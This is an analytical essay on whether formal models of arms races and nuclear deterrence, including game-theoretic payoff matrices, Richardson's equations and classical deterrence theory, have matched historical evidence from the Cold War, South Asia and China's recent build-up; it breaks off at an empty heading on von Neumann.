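# Have Formal Models of Races and Deterrence Predicted How Real Actors Behaved?

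## What a formal model predicts and how to check it

A formal model describes a situation in mathematics. The modeller writes down who the actors are, what each can do and what each wants, then derives how they will behave. Scholars have built such models of war and rivalry for about a century. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War, as Smith (2020) recounts in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which founded game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists, political scientists and military analysts adopted the theory. Researchers now use the same tools to reason about companies and states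 that compete to develop artificial intelligence.

The mathematics guarantees that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. It does not guarantee that real governments or firms behave that way.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

In *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, Zagare and Slantchev define a game as any situation in which the outcome depends on the choices of two or more actors, called players. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Modellers usually treat an equilibrium as the prediction because, at any other set of choices, at least one player would gain by choosing differently. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium, if players may also choose at random.

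Two hostile states, A and B, each decide whether to build a new weapon or hold back. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by building. If B builds, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by building. A does better by building in either case. B faces the same numbers, so both build and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if neither had built. Both building is the only equilibrium, because a state that stopped alone would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either state could go from 3 to 5 by building.

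This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, named after a story that the Princeton mathematician A. W. Tucker made up for psychology students, about two prisoners who each do better by confessing, no matter what the other does. Scholars of conflict soon saw it as an explanation for arms races that were expensive for both sides and made neither safer.

That conclusion depends on the payoffs, though. Suppose that building alone is worth 2 to a state instead of 5, because the state wants safety more than advantage. Holding back is now the best response to a rival that holds back (3 against 2), and building is still the best response to a rival that builds. The game has two equilibria, one peaceful and one armed, and which one the states reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Game theorists call this the Stag Hunt. The political scientist Robert Jervis used it in 1978 to model states that arm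 out of fear, as O'Neill (1990) notes in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*. So whether an arms race is a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt depends on what governments want, which nobody can observe directly. One researcher, Plous, tried asking by sending questionnaires about the benefits of large cuts in the superpowers' nuclear arsenals to every member of the US Senate and the Soviet Politburo, among other bodies. Thirty-two senators and no Politburo members replied.

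Repetition can also change the prediction. If A and B face the original choice every year, A can respond to B's building by building in every later year. B then gains 2 once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in each year that follows (1 instead of 3). Restraint therefore becomes an equilibrium if both states care enough about later years. Building every year remains an equilibrium, so the repeated game allows both a permanent arms race and lasting restraint.

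The other game that dominates this literature is Chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses face. Each wants the other to yield, and the worst result for both comes if neither does. Zagare and Slantchev give payoffs from 4 (best) to 1 (worst):

| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A stands firm** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

The game has one equilibrium in which A stands firm and B yields, and another in which the reverse happens. Nothing in the game favours one over the other. In a third equilibrium, both players choose at random. Finding it requires treating the payoffs as measured amounts and not just as rankings. If B yields with probability *p*, A expects 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from yielding and 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from standing firm. The two are equal when *p* is one half. If both players yield half the time, neither can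 gain by doing anything else, and they crash in one play out of four.

### Forecasts, directional predictions and fitted explanations

People use "prediction" for three different kinds of claim. A forecast gives the outcome of one event, such as a particular government backing down in a particular crisis. A directional prediction, which economists call a comparative static, gives the direction in which behaviour shifts when one condition changes. In an explanation fitted afterwards, the modeller starts from a known outcome and looks for a game that would have produced it.

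Chicken is nearly useless for forecasting a particular crisis because it doesn't predict which side will yield, but it does predict the direction in which behavior shifts when the payoffs change. If the payoff from a crash drops from 1 to −10, the same calculation has each player yielding 12 times in 13, and crashes fall from one play in four to one in 169. A scholar who can't predict how next month's crisis will end can still check whether confrontations end in disaster less often as weapons become more destructive.

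Some directional predictions are a demanding test because they are counterintuitive. If the crash becomes worse for A alone, then in the random-choice equilibrium A behaves exactly as before and B yields more often, because B's odds of yielding must rise to keep A indifferent between its two options. Most people would expect A to grow more cautious. If real actors do the opposite of what the equilibrium predicts, it does not describe them, however well the game seems to fit the situation.

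Many models are fitted to events whose outcomes are already known. In *Military Decision and Game Theory* (1954), O. G. Haywood analysed two battle decisions of the Second World War and concluded that the commanders on both sides had chosen equilibrium strategies, which he took as support for the theory. *A Game-Theoretic History of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Zagare, 2014) surveys the many game models of the 1962 crisis, in which the Soviet Union withdrew nuclear missiles from Cuba under American pressure. Zagare judged every earlier explanation incomplete or deficient in some way. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) adds a version of Chicken that unfolds over time. All these models have to end with the known outcome, so reaching it is not evidence for any of them. O'Neill points out that a modeller of a past event can claim no credit for prediction, though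 the model may help to organise the story of what each side decided. A fitted model has stronger support if it also fits other crises without alteration.

### Why the historical record can mislead

Directional predictions look easy to test, because a scholar can compare many cases. The record has traps in it all the same.

The selection effect distorts evidence because we observe only the cases that actors chose to enter. Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening to harm an opponent who takes it, and the classical theory holds that more believable threats deter better. To check this, scholars examined crises in which one state threatened another and a third promised to defend the target. But a challenger that expects the defender to fight will usually not start such a crisis, and those that start one anyway are unusually determined and unlikely to back down. Fearon (2002), in *Selection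 Effects and Deterrence*, argued that the most believable threats should therefore fail most often among observed crises, even if believable threats prevent many other crises.

Fearon's argument can explain why two pairs of researchers reached very different results using the same definition of deterrence. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett counted 34 successes in 58 crises. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only ten of those cases and found at most two successes. They excluded many crises because they doubted that one side or the other seriously meant to fight. On Fearon's account, excluding those crises removes successes and keeps failures.

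Different models can also predict the same data. In Richardson's equations, each side arms in response to the other, and he took the steep growth in the military spending of Europe's two alliances between 1908 and 1914 as support for them. As Smith points out, arms industries and ministries inside each country could have produced the same growth without any reaction to the rival. Two countries that were both responding to a third could also have produced it. Telling these explanations apart requires a situation in which they predict different behavior, such as when a country's rival cuts its forces for reasons of its own, rather than more data of the same kind.

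Testing a model also requires auxiliary assumptions, the extra decisions that connect it to measurements. To test a model of arming, a researcher must choose a measure of arms, such as money spent, the share of national income or the number of warheads. Comparing two countries' budgets also requires an exchange rate, and Smith reports that results can be quite sensitive to which one is used. Because a test bears on the model and its auxiliary assumptions together, a failed prediction does not show which of them is wrong. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem. It lets a defender of the model blame the exchange rate when a prediction fails. A researcher who tries enough measures will also probably find one that agrees with the model.

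### Four questions for any model

A prediction should be stated before the event, because a modeller who knows the outcome can adjust the payoffs until the game produces it, perhaps without noticing. Forecasting contests prevent this by collecting answers in advance. A directional prediction can meet the same standard if the modeller derived it before the data were gathered.

One test of a model is whether it rules anything out. The single-play Prisoner's Dilemma rules out three of its four outcomes, but Chicken rules out none, because players who choose at random can end up in any of them, including the crash. Calling a crisis "a game of Chicken" therefore does not by itself predict how it will end. Smith makes a similar complaint about Richardson's equations, that they left it unclear what evidence would falsify them.

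One test of a formal model is whether it predicts better than a simple rule, such as "the trend continues" or "next year will be like this year." This test is hard to pass with military budgets because, as Smith notes, last year's level of arms is typically a very strong predictor of this year's. An arms-race model can therefore track the figures closely almost entirely because budgets change slowly.

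Checking a model includes asking whether the actors acted for the reason it gives, and one of Haywood's cases shows why. He had analysed the defeat of the German Seventh Army near Avranches in 1944, which earlier accounts credited to the American commander's foresight. Documents released later showed that the Allies had intercepted Hitler's message to his general and that the story of the commander's foresight was a cover for this secret, so the decision Haywood modelled had never taken place. By then his article was among the most cited in military operations research, according to *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence*, a later account of the affair.

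O'Neill also reports a more encouraging example, from fighting between British road convoys and insurgents in Malaya. The insurgents could storm a convoy or snipe at it, and a different formation suited each kind of attack. They could have exploited a predictable choice, so game theory recommends choosing the formation at random. The officers were already doing this. Each day one of them hid a piece of grass in one hand, and a comrade picked a hand to decide the formation. Their behaviour matched the model and, as far as anyone can tell, their reason for it did too.

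### Did game theory shape nuclear strategy?

All four questions are harder to answer if the actors had studied the model. When officials learn from a theory how to behave and then behave that way, their conduct shows that the theory persuaded them, but it is much weaker evidence that the theory described how people act anyway. How far this happened in the Cold War is disputed.

O'Neill calls it a myth that game theory guided American nuclear strategy, and he has good evidence. Many historians have believed it, and Lawrence Freedman wrote in his standard history that until the mid-1960s no serious strategist could do without matrices. But a survey of 177 nuclear strategists outside government found only two mathematicians. Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, a leading centre for nuclear strategy, estimated that its reports might fill twenty feet of shelf, and that the pages discussing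 concepts from game theory could be counted on one hand. The philosopher Bertrand Russell compared the arms race to the teenage dare Chicken in 1957, but Anatol Rapoport didn't turn it into the familiar matrix until 1965, when the main ideas of nuclear strategy were already in place. Both men were peace activists. The RAND Corporation, the research institute that advised the US Air Force, did employ game theorists, but O'Neill finds that they worked almost entirely on military tactics.

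The economist Thomas Schelling is the hardest case to classify. He won a Nobel prize for game-theoretic work on conflict, and he introduced the idea of "stability", meaning that the superpowers are less likely to fight if each can protect its weapons for retaliation. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, traces that idea to the models of national income that Schelling had learned as a young economist, but grants that the 1958 paper on it starts from a genuine game. Schelling said in 1964 that blaming game theory for strategic thinking was "not a bad guess" but a wrong one. Yet Jervis (2016), in *Thomas C. Schelling*, remembers him complaining about a critic who claimed that his insights had not needed game theory, and asking how the man could know how he had arrived at his ideas.

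Other scholars still see game theory as a strong influence. *The Science of Strategy*, a chapter on the theory of deterrence and coercion, counts it among the methods behind much of RAND's theorising. *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality* (Weintraub 2016) reviews a history in which ideas about nuclear war and the game of Chicken developed together. *Deterrence* (Amadae 2015) makes the strongest claim, arguing that anyone who models nuclear security as a Prisoner's Dilemma and accepts game theory's idea of rational choice has to end up with a policy of being ready to fight and win a long nuclear war. President Jimmy Carter committed the United States to that policy in a directive he signed in 1980.

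The two camps are partly talking about different things. O'Neill asks who wrote down a game and solved it, and his evidence on that narrow point is hard to refute. Amadae is writing about a style of reasoning, which people can pick up without ever seeing a payoff matrix. She quotes the political scientists Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal, who held that deterrence theory had affected American foreign policy more than any rival theory, and that its power was "conceptual, not mathematical". If they are right, the idea O'Neill calls a myth is wrong only about the mathematics.

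A theory is harder to test when the people whose behavior it predicts may have been persuaded by it. Schelling argued that a government can win a confrontation by ensuring that it would suffer if it backed down, for example by staking its reputation in public. Scholars later found many instances of this tactic, but Jervis suspects that some of them exist because decision-makers had found Schelling convincing, and calls this possibly "a theory validating itself through persuasion". In 1961, during the confrontation over Berlin, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy put one of Schelling's papers into President Kennedy's weekend reading. American policy changed soon afterwards, though Jervis thinks it impossible to know whether the paper was the cause. American conduct after about 1960 is therefore doubtful evidence for Schelling's ideas, even where it fits them well, but crises from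 before he wrote do not have this problem.

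## Arms build-ups as action and reaction

Richardson published his arms-race equations in 1919, too late to influence the governments whose arming he described. By the late 1960s, however, many American officials believed in action-reaction, the claim that each side arms because the other does, and this belief helped persuade them to give up most missile defence. The idea can therefore be tested both as a pair of equations and as advice that a government acted on.

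### Richardson's equations

Let *x* be country A's level of arms and *y* country B's. Richardson wrote:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side of the first equation is the rate at which A's arms grow. The term *ky* is A's reaction to B's arms, and *k* sets its strength. The term −*ax* is fatigue, meaning that the more arms A already has, the more their burden slows further arming. The constant *g* is grievance, which makes A arm even against an unarmed neighbour. The letters *l*, *b* and *h* are the corresponding constants for B.

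A's arms stop changing when ky − ax + g = 0, and B's when lx − by + h = 0. Solving the two together gives a single resting point:

x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl), y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl)

Whether arms settle there depends on how strong the reactions are relative to the fatigue. Suppose A ends up one unit above its resting level. B then moves towards a level l/b units higher, and A responds to that increase with one of kl/ab units. If kl is smaller than ab, each round of responses is smaller than the last and both countries drift back, but if kl is larger, each round is bigger and arms grow without limit. Stability therefore requires ab > kl. The same condition follows from the system's two growth rates, which add up to −(a + b) and multiply to ab − kl, so both are negative only when ab exceeds kl.

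If k = l = 0.5, a = b = 1 and g = h = 10, then ab is 1, kl is 0.25, and the formula gives a resting point of 20 for each country. At that level, reaction and grievance each add 10 and fatigue takes away 20. Two countries that start from nothing reach about 12.6 after two periods and 19 after six. If k and l are 1.2 instead, kl is 1.44. The same two countries then reach 86 after five periods and about 320 after ten, and their arms keep growing without limit. The formula still gives a resting point, but it is −50 for each country, which is impossible because a country can't have a negative quantity of arms.

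In the stable case, the model predicts that a rise in one side's grievance will raise both sides' arms. If A's grievance rises from 10 to 16 and B's parameters stay the same, A's resting level goes from 20 to 28 and B's from 20 to 24. B arms more only because A did. An equal cut in A's grievance would lower B's resting level by the same amount.

When grievances are negative (in effect, goodwill), the outcome in the unstable case depends on where the two countries start. With k = l = 1.2 and g = h = −10, the resting point is +50. Two countries that start above 50 keep building up their arms, while two that start below it disarm completely. Anyone who believes that a single act of restraint could reverse an arms race is implicitly assuming something like this case.

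Nobody in Richardson's model chooses anything, so its resting point is not an equilibrium in the game theorist's sense. In *Arming and Arms Races*, Fearon (2011) lists this as a basic gap in the model. Richardson knew this and said he was describing "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

He was less clear about what the letters measured. Smith notes that *a* and *b*, for example, could stand for exhaustion, as Richardson intended, for the speed at which a country moves towards the force it wants, or for bureaucratic inertia. The equation is the same in each case, but a value of *a* that is plausible for exhaustion may be implausible for inertia, so researchers can't easily tell whether their estimate of *a* is reasonable.

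### Looking for the reaction in the figures

Some governments have made it a policy to set their own arms levels by those of other countries. Before the First World War, for example, Britain aimed to have a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. It is harder to tell whether such reactions are common and steady enough to show up in the data.

Researchers test the model by turning it into a yearly rule, in which A's arms this year equal (1 − a) times its arms last year, plus *k* times B's arms last year, plus *g*. They then estimate *k* and *l* from budgets or weapon counts. If *k* is near zero, A did not visibly respond to B.

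Richardson's own test, on the European alliances of 1908–14, was looser than this. He found the exponential growth that the unstable case implies, but this did not rule out the other explanations already described. He also noted that other wars had begun without an arms race.

Estimates for the United States and the Soviet Union are disappointing for Richardson's model, even though the pair should be its best case, since each named the other as its main enemy for forty years. A statistical study published in 1986 used two decades of American and Soviet stockpile totals and found no evidence of a nuclear arms race. American forces did not respond to Soviet ones. Soviet forces did seem to respond to American strength, but they grew as it declined, the opposite of what the model predicts. The study also blamed American welfare spending and called for a missile shield, but its failure to find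 an arms race is far from enough to support those conclusions.

Budgets show a similar pattern. *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) reports that American defence spending fell by 38 per cent in real terms between 1968 and 1978, while the Soviet Union greatly enlarged its nuclear forces. The study was published by the National Institute for Public Policy, which favours American nuclear modernisation and missile defence. It also quotes an official Pentagon history from 1981, which found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and concluded that the details did not support any sweeping generalisation about action-reaction cycles. The same sentence of the history also rejected sweeping claims about "inexorable Soviet designs", which fits the institute's position less well.

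The action-reaction model fits India and Pakistan better. Smith and J. Paul Dunne reviewed evidence of a fairly stable relation between the two countries' military spending, in constant dollars, from 1962 to 1997. The relation seems to have broken down after 1997, at about the time both countries went nuclear. One possible reason is that one side's nuclear weapons change the value of the other side's additional conventional weapons, so the old coefficients no longer apply. Forecasts based on the earlier relation would have been wrong after 1997, when they mattered most.

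Smith concludes from the whole literature that there is limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. Results change with the measure of spending, the other variables in the equation and its mathematical form. Spending also measures what a country puts into its military, but two countries can get very different forces for the same money. Smith allows that arms races may be particular decisions by particular people that follow no general law. The German scholar Dieter Senghaas went further, arguing that studies of how individual weapons came about made action-reaction "highly dubious, if not completely false", because national armaments policy follows its own imperatives.

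A regression that finds no reaction is still weak evidence that rivals ignored each other. A country can answer bombers with air defences, which a regression of one side's bombers on the other's would miss. Trachtenberg and colleagues suggest that American air defences in the 1950s may have led the Soviet Union to put less into its bomber force. If so, the Soviet Union did react, but in the opposite direction from the one in the equations. The statistics do count against a steady, like-for-like response that could be used to forecast next year's arsenal.

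### McNamara's version

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, gave the idea its best-known form in a speech on 18 September 1967. He said that nuclear build-ups on either side "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side", whatever either side intends. His main example was missile defence.

McNamara's mechanism is narrower than Richardson's. Each superpower wanted to be certain that it could destroy the other in retaliation. Suppose that this takes 200 warheads arriving on target, and that the rival builds a defence that stops half of those launched. The first country now needs to launch 400. McNamara had told Congress in 1966 that the Soviet Union could offset an American defence for substantially less than the defence would cost. He therefore expected a heavy American system to produce more Soviet missiles and little extra safety. In his 1967 speech, he also announced a thin system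 meant to defend against China.

Others conversely concluded that without American defences the Soviet build-up would slow or stop. Herbert Scoville, a former senior official at the US arms control agency, wrote in 1972 that the Russians would then have little excuse to keep building missile silos. George Rathjens, an MIT professor who had served in the Pentagon, expected a good agreement on defences to greatly reduce the incentive to add missiles or fit them with multiple warheads.

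McNamara's claim that defences lead the other side to build missiles does not imply that it would stop building them if the defences were removed, because other causes may remain. In Richardson's equations, B arms partly in response to A's arms and partly because of its own grievance, and the arming driven by grievance continues whatever A does. Political debate at the time tended to merge the two claims, and critics of action-reaction have mostly attacked the second.

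### American forecasts of Soviet missiles

Rathjens also thought that reactions were often premature or exaggerated. Planners who fear the worst will overestimate the rival's future forces, build forces to counter that estimate and so give the rival a real build-up to respond to. This version implies that forecasts should mostly be too high, which can be tested.

Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, checked in 1974. In two articles in *Foreign Policy* he compared past American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers with what the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that the forecasts had often been too low. Declassified estimates let anyone repeat the exercise. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of the CIA's work, gives year-by-year figures for intercontinental missiles, including these:

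| Date of estimate | Forecast of Soviet launchers | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| June 1961 | up to 400 by mid-1964 | 209 |
| October 1963 | 400–700 by mid-1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

Wohlstetter was right about the underestimates of the 1960s, but the estimates of 1957 to 1961 were far too high. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* puts the later underestimates at about as many launchers as the earlier overestimates, though the underestimates were a much smaller share of the Soviet force.

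The inflated forecasts came while the United States was planning its missile force, which McNamara later froze at 1,000 Minuteman silos. The Soviet Union had 209 launchers in the mid-1960s and then built more very fast. A defender of action-reaction can read this sequence as one American overreaction followed by a long Soviet effort to catch up. American intelligence took a similar view in 1965, writing that the large American force "almost certainly influences the USSR to increase its force".

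Catching up doesn't explain why the Soviet Union went on to 1,601 missiles. Garthoff offers a partial explanation. About 310 of these missiles were aimed at targets around the Soviet Union's borders, and Moscow had also been worried about China since the late 1950s. The Soviet Union was reacting to several rivals, which a two-country model cannot capture.

The forecasts of the 1960s were so low because the analysts assumed that the Soviet leaders wanted only "a satisfactory deterrent" and would see no point in trying to match the United States, since Washington would notice and build more. The second assumption is an action-reaction argument. The analysts put it in writing in 1964, years before the outcome, so its failure is stronger evidence than most of the regressions.

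Counting launchers also leaves out what the missiles could do. In the Arms Control Association's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019), Paul S. Warnke, whose grandfather had compared the superpowers to apes on a treadmill in a 1975 reply to Wohlstetter, accuses Wohlstetter of cherry-picking. Warnke says that American governments regularly overestimated Soviet multiple warheads and missile accuracy, and that Wohlstetter ignored this. Gregory Jones, who compiled many of Wohlstetter's figures, replies that Wohlstetter's articles were meant to supply facts and that they also showed the American strategic arsenal shrinking.

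*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) supports Warnke on accuracy and warheads. It found that the United States seriously overestimated the capabilities of the Soviet missile force in the 1970s. Some projections gave the force as many as 14,000 warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles by the mid-1980s. The Soviet Union had a little over 10,000 strategic warheads of every kind in the late 1980s. American analysts therefore underestimated the number of Soviet launchers and overestimated Soviet capability during much of the same period, so each side of the argument can cite a measure that supports it.

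### What happened after the limits on missile defence

In 1972 the superpowers signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences. Soviet strategic warheads rose from about 2,500 that year to more than 10,000 in the late 1980s, by the figures that Trachtenberg and colleagues cite. The action-reaction thesis had implied that limiting defences would slow the Soviet build-up. The strategist Colin Gray wrote in 1979 that the thesis was "logical and reasonable; it just happened to be wrong", because it neglected the domestic forces driving the competition.

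American multiple warheads are also a problem for the theory. One reason the United States put several warheads on a missile was to overwhelm Soviet defences, and in the late 1960s intelligence estimates raised the possibility of up to 7,000 Soviet interceptor launchers. The treaty and a later protocol limited the Soviet Union to one site with 100 launchers, but the United States still deployed multiple warheads. Podvig puts its land-based intercontinental force at about 2,200 warheads by the mid-1970s. The Soviet Union, which first deployed multiple-warhead missiles in 1974, was then adding about 500 warheads a year. In Richardson's equations a smaller threat produces a smaller response, but the United States kept these weapons after the threat they were built to meet failed to appear.

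Defenders of the action-reaction theory reasonably reply that the 1972 agreements capped launchers but did not limit warheads, so both sides put more warheads on each launcher. The Soviet surge of the later 1970s also came a few years after the American one, as a delayed reaction would. Some defenders went further and said that even small American defences were enough to keep the Soviet Union building, but the theory rules out very little once it is amended in this way.

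The critics' case also has a gap, because the Soviet build-up after the treaty does not show how much the Soviet Union would have built against a large American defence. The United States never built one, so McNamara's original prediction went untested. The best evidence is second-hand. Drawing on comments by a Soviet defence official, Nikolai Detinov, William Odom, a former head of the US National Security Agency, wrote that the treaty seemed to have allowed more Soviet offensive weapons than there would otherwise have been. The suggested reason is that, without a costly race in defences, Moscow could spend more on missiles.

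Trachtenberg and colleagues rely heavily on interviews with former American officials, many of whom dismiss action-reaction outright. These officials know what Washington was thinking, but their evidence on Soviet motives is weaker. A more useful source on those motives is a 1995 study for the Pentagon, which concluded that the Soviet Union did respond to American advances in technology, but that the quantity of its weapons came mainly from a defence industry that needed steady production. This would explain why regressions on quantities show so little reaction. It also fits the judgement in Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, which is milder than his reputation suggests. He agreed with Wohlstetter that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs, but he called the popular belief in one "not unreasonable", since each superpower watched the other's programmes almost desperately.

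### China's arsenal

China faced two rivals with enormous arsenals for most of the Cold War but built few nuclear weapons, though American analysts repeatedly expected it to build more. According to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected in 1984 that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 that it would have over 460 by 2020. The Pentagon's estimate in 2020 was in the low 200s.

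China's arsenal then roughly tripled, to about 620 warheads by the current estimate of Kristensen and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists. The Federation attributes the growth mainly to new land-based missiles, including those for three silo fields that outside researchers found in 2021. The fields have room for up to 320 launchers. The estimate is uncertain because Kristensen and colleagues can reach 620 only by assuming that China has already made warheads, perhaps 160, for silos it is still filling.

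The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030. Kristensen and colleagues think it simply extended the growth rate of 2019–23. The Pentagon has stopped publishing an earlier projection of 1,500 by 2035. Yenişafak's *Asian nuclear powers expand arsenals as China adds warheads* (2026), a news report on the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives an increase of 20 during 2025, whereas passing 1,000 by 2030 would take roughly 75 to 95 a year from here. That could still happen if China fills its silos quickly.

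Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, also published by the National Institute for Public Policy, quotes an American general as saying that China "has outpaced every previous estimate that we've made". China did not outpace the forecasts of 1984 and 1999, so the remark is wrong about the longer record, though it may be right about the past few years.

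Richardson's equations do not easily produce this path if their coefficients are fixed. China's reaction to the superpowers would have to stay close to zero for decades and then become large when the American stockpile was more than 85 per cent below its Cold War peak. A defender of the model could say that China was reacting to something other than warhead numbers, such as American missile defences or the accuracy of American weapons. A critic could say that China had become rich enough to build what it had long wanted. The warhead totals are consistent with both explanations, and Chinese leaders have barely acknowledged the new silos and have not explained them.

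One useful warning from the model is that a third nuclear power can set off an unlimited build-up even when any two of the countries would reach stable levels of arms. Suppose that each country's reaction coefficient is 0.6 and its fatigue is 1. Any two such countries stabilise, because the product of their reaction coefficients, 0.36, is less than the product of their fatigue, 1. If three such countries each react to both of the others, the combined reaction is 1.2, which exceeds the fatigue, so all three arm without limit. Nobody has reliable coefficients for the United States, Russia and China, so it is unknown whether they resemble this example. China also still has far fewer warheads than the other two. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, count about 9,745 warheads in the world's military stockpiles in January 2026. SIPRI attributes about 83 per cent of them to Russia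 and the United States, and China has about 6 per cent.

### Do arms races end in war?

Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, wrote after the war that "great armaments lead inevitably to war". Richardson cited him and linked runaway arming to the outbreak of fighting. But Richardson's equations do not include that link, because they contain no decision to attack. Smith remarks that exponential growth in arms could just as well end in bankruptcy.

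The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito argued the opposite in the 1980s. In their account, an arms race may lead to peace, because two states that both arm heavily can reach a point where each could retaliate so destructively that neither dares to attack.

Fearon's model shows how this can work when states do make choices. Each year two equal states decide whether to build one more unit of arms and then whether to attack. An attacker wins if it has at least *m* times as many arms as the defender. If both have *n* units and only one builds another, it has n + 1 against n. That is too few to win if n + 1 is less than mn, which is true when n exceeds 1/(m − 1). The states build up to the first level where this holds, then stop, and neither attacks. That level is one unit each if attackers need a three-to-one advantage, three if they need 1.5 to one, and eleven if they need 1.1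 to one.

A richer version of the model allows for war. If building enough arms to be safe would cost too much, the two states fight at the outset. Otherwise they race, and a race between equals ends peacefully. If one state is greedier or can build faster, the two act partly at random, and one may get far enough ahead to attack.

Political scientists have mostly run a simpler test, counting how many disputes became wars with and without an arms race beforehand. Michael Wallace started the debate in 1979. Paul Diehl and Susan Sample counted the cases again, and a recent study repeats the count with newer data on confrontations between strategic rivals.

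| Count | Wars among disputes after an arms race | Wars among other disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Recent tally | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Wallace's result has not held up. He never published his index of arms races, and Diehl could not reproduce it. The formula probably also included cases in which only one side was arming. Wallace split the two world wars into many pairs of states and counted each pair as a separate case, so those two wars supplied most of his evidence. When Diehl recounted the cases, he found a difference small enough to be due to chance.

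Sample's figures are more persuasive. If arms races and war were unrelated, about 6 of her 53 arms-race disputes would be expected to become wars, but 14 did. A gap that large would occur by chance about three times in 10,000. The rates in the recent tally are nearly the same across a much larger set of cases, although its measure of build-ups is still provisional. A dispute that follows an arms race seems to be two or three times as likely to become a war as one that doesn't. But roughly four in five such disputes stopped short of war, so Grey's "inevitably" was wrong. In the recent tally, 90 per cent of the wars happened without a mutual build-up.

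None of this shows that the arming caused the wars. States with a bitter quarrel, for instance over territory, are more likely both to arm and to fight. Imagine 1,000 disputes, of which 100 are bitter. Whether or not the states have armed, 40 per cent of the bitter disputes and 5 per cent of the others become wars. An arms race precedes half of the bitter disputes and one in nine of the others. Then 25 of the 150 disputes preceded by an arms race become wars (17 per cent), compared with 60 of the other 850 (7 per cent). That is close to the pattern in the real data, even though arming has no effect in this example.

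Causation can also run the other way, because a government that expects a war will arm for it. Researchers could account for this by comparing disputes that were equally bitter beforehand, but nobody has a good measure of bitterness that doesn't depend on how much the two sides were arming.

The counts are even less able to test Intriligator and Brito's model. They include only disputes that had already begun, so they omit pairs of states that armed, assessed each other's forces and then avoided a dispute. Because of this selection effect, which Fearon described for deterrence, arms races could look dangerous in the table even if they prevent many wars.

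## Whether nuclear weapons prevent war

Intriligator and Brito's argument belongs to classical deterrence theory, which strategists developed after 1945 to explain how nuclear weapons might prevent war. The United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, as the theory predicts. Scholars still disagree about whether the theory explains this, partly because the most famous mathematician of the period expected the two countries to fight.

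### Classical deterrence step by step

The theory starts from second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Missile submarines provide it, because an attacker can't count on finding them all.

Suppose that leaving things as they are is worth 0 to a government, attacking without suffering retaliation is worth 1, and attacking and suffering retaliation is worth −100. If *r* is the probability of retaliation, attacking is worth (1 − *r*) − 100*r* on average. This is negative whenever *r* is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent, so a rational government attacks only if it is about 99 per cent sure of escaping retaliation. If both sides can retaliate, neither attacks. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international politics, concluded that the probability of war between nuclear rivals "approaches zero" as war becomes more destructive.

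But *r* combines the chance that the victim's weapons survive with the chance that its leaders choose to use them, and submarines improve only the first. Once deterrence has failed, retaliation can't undo the attack and may bring further strikes, so leaders have little reason to carry out the threat. In Chicken, the game that many strategists used for nuclear rivalry, a state under attack does better by giving in than by fighting back, so an attacker that foresees this can strike safely.

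Bernard Brodie, one of the first nuclear strategists, answered that the enemy must expect the victim to be "vindictive and irrational", and Schelling argued along similar lines. Zagare objects in *Perfect Deterrence Theory* that this requires leaders to be rational when an opponent is deterring them and irrational when they are deterring the opponent. A theory that allows both can explain any outcome. The objection is logically sound, but it matters less for an attack on a state's own territory, because in the example a 1 per cent chance of a furious response is enough to deter. It is more serious when a state promises to retaliate on behalf of an ally.

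The early Cold War also fits the theory poorly. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons until 1949, and the United States kept a large lead through the 1950s. If expected losses alone had determined its decisions, the United States should have exploited this advantage, but it didn't. Waltz himself acknowledged that the theory needed an extra assumption to cover those years.

### Von Neumann's prediction

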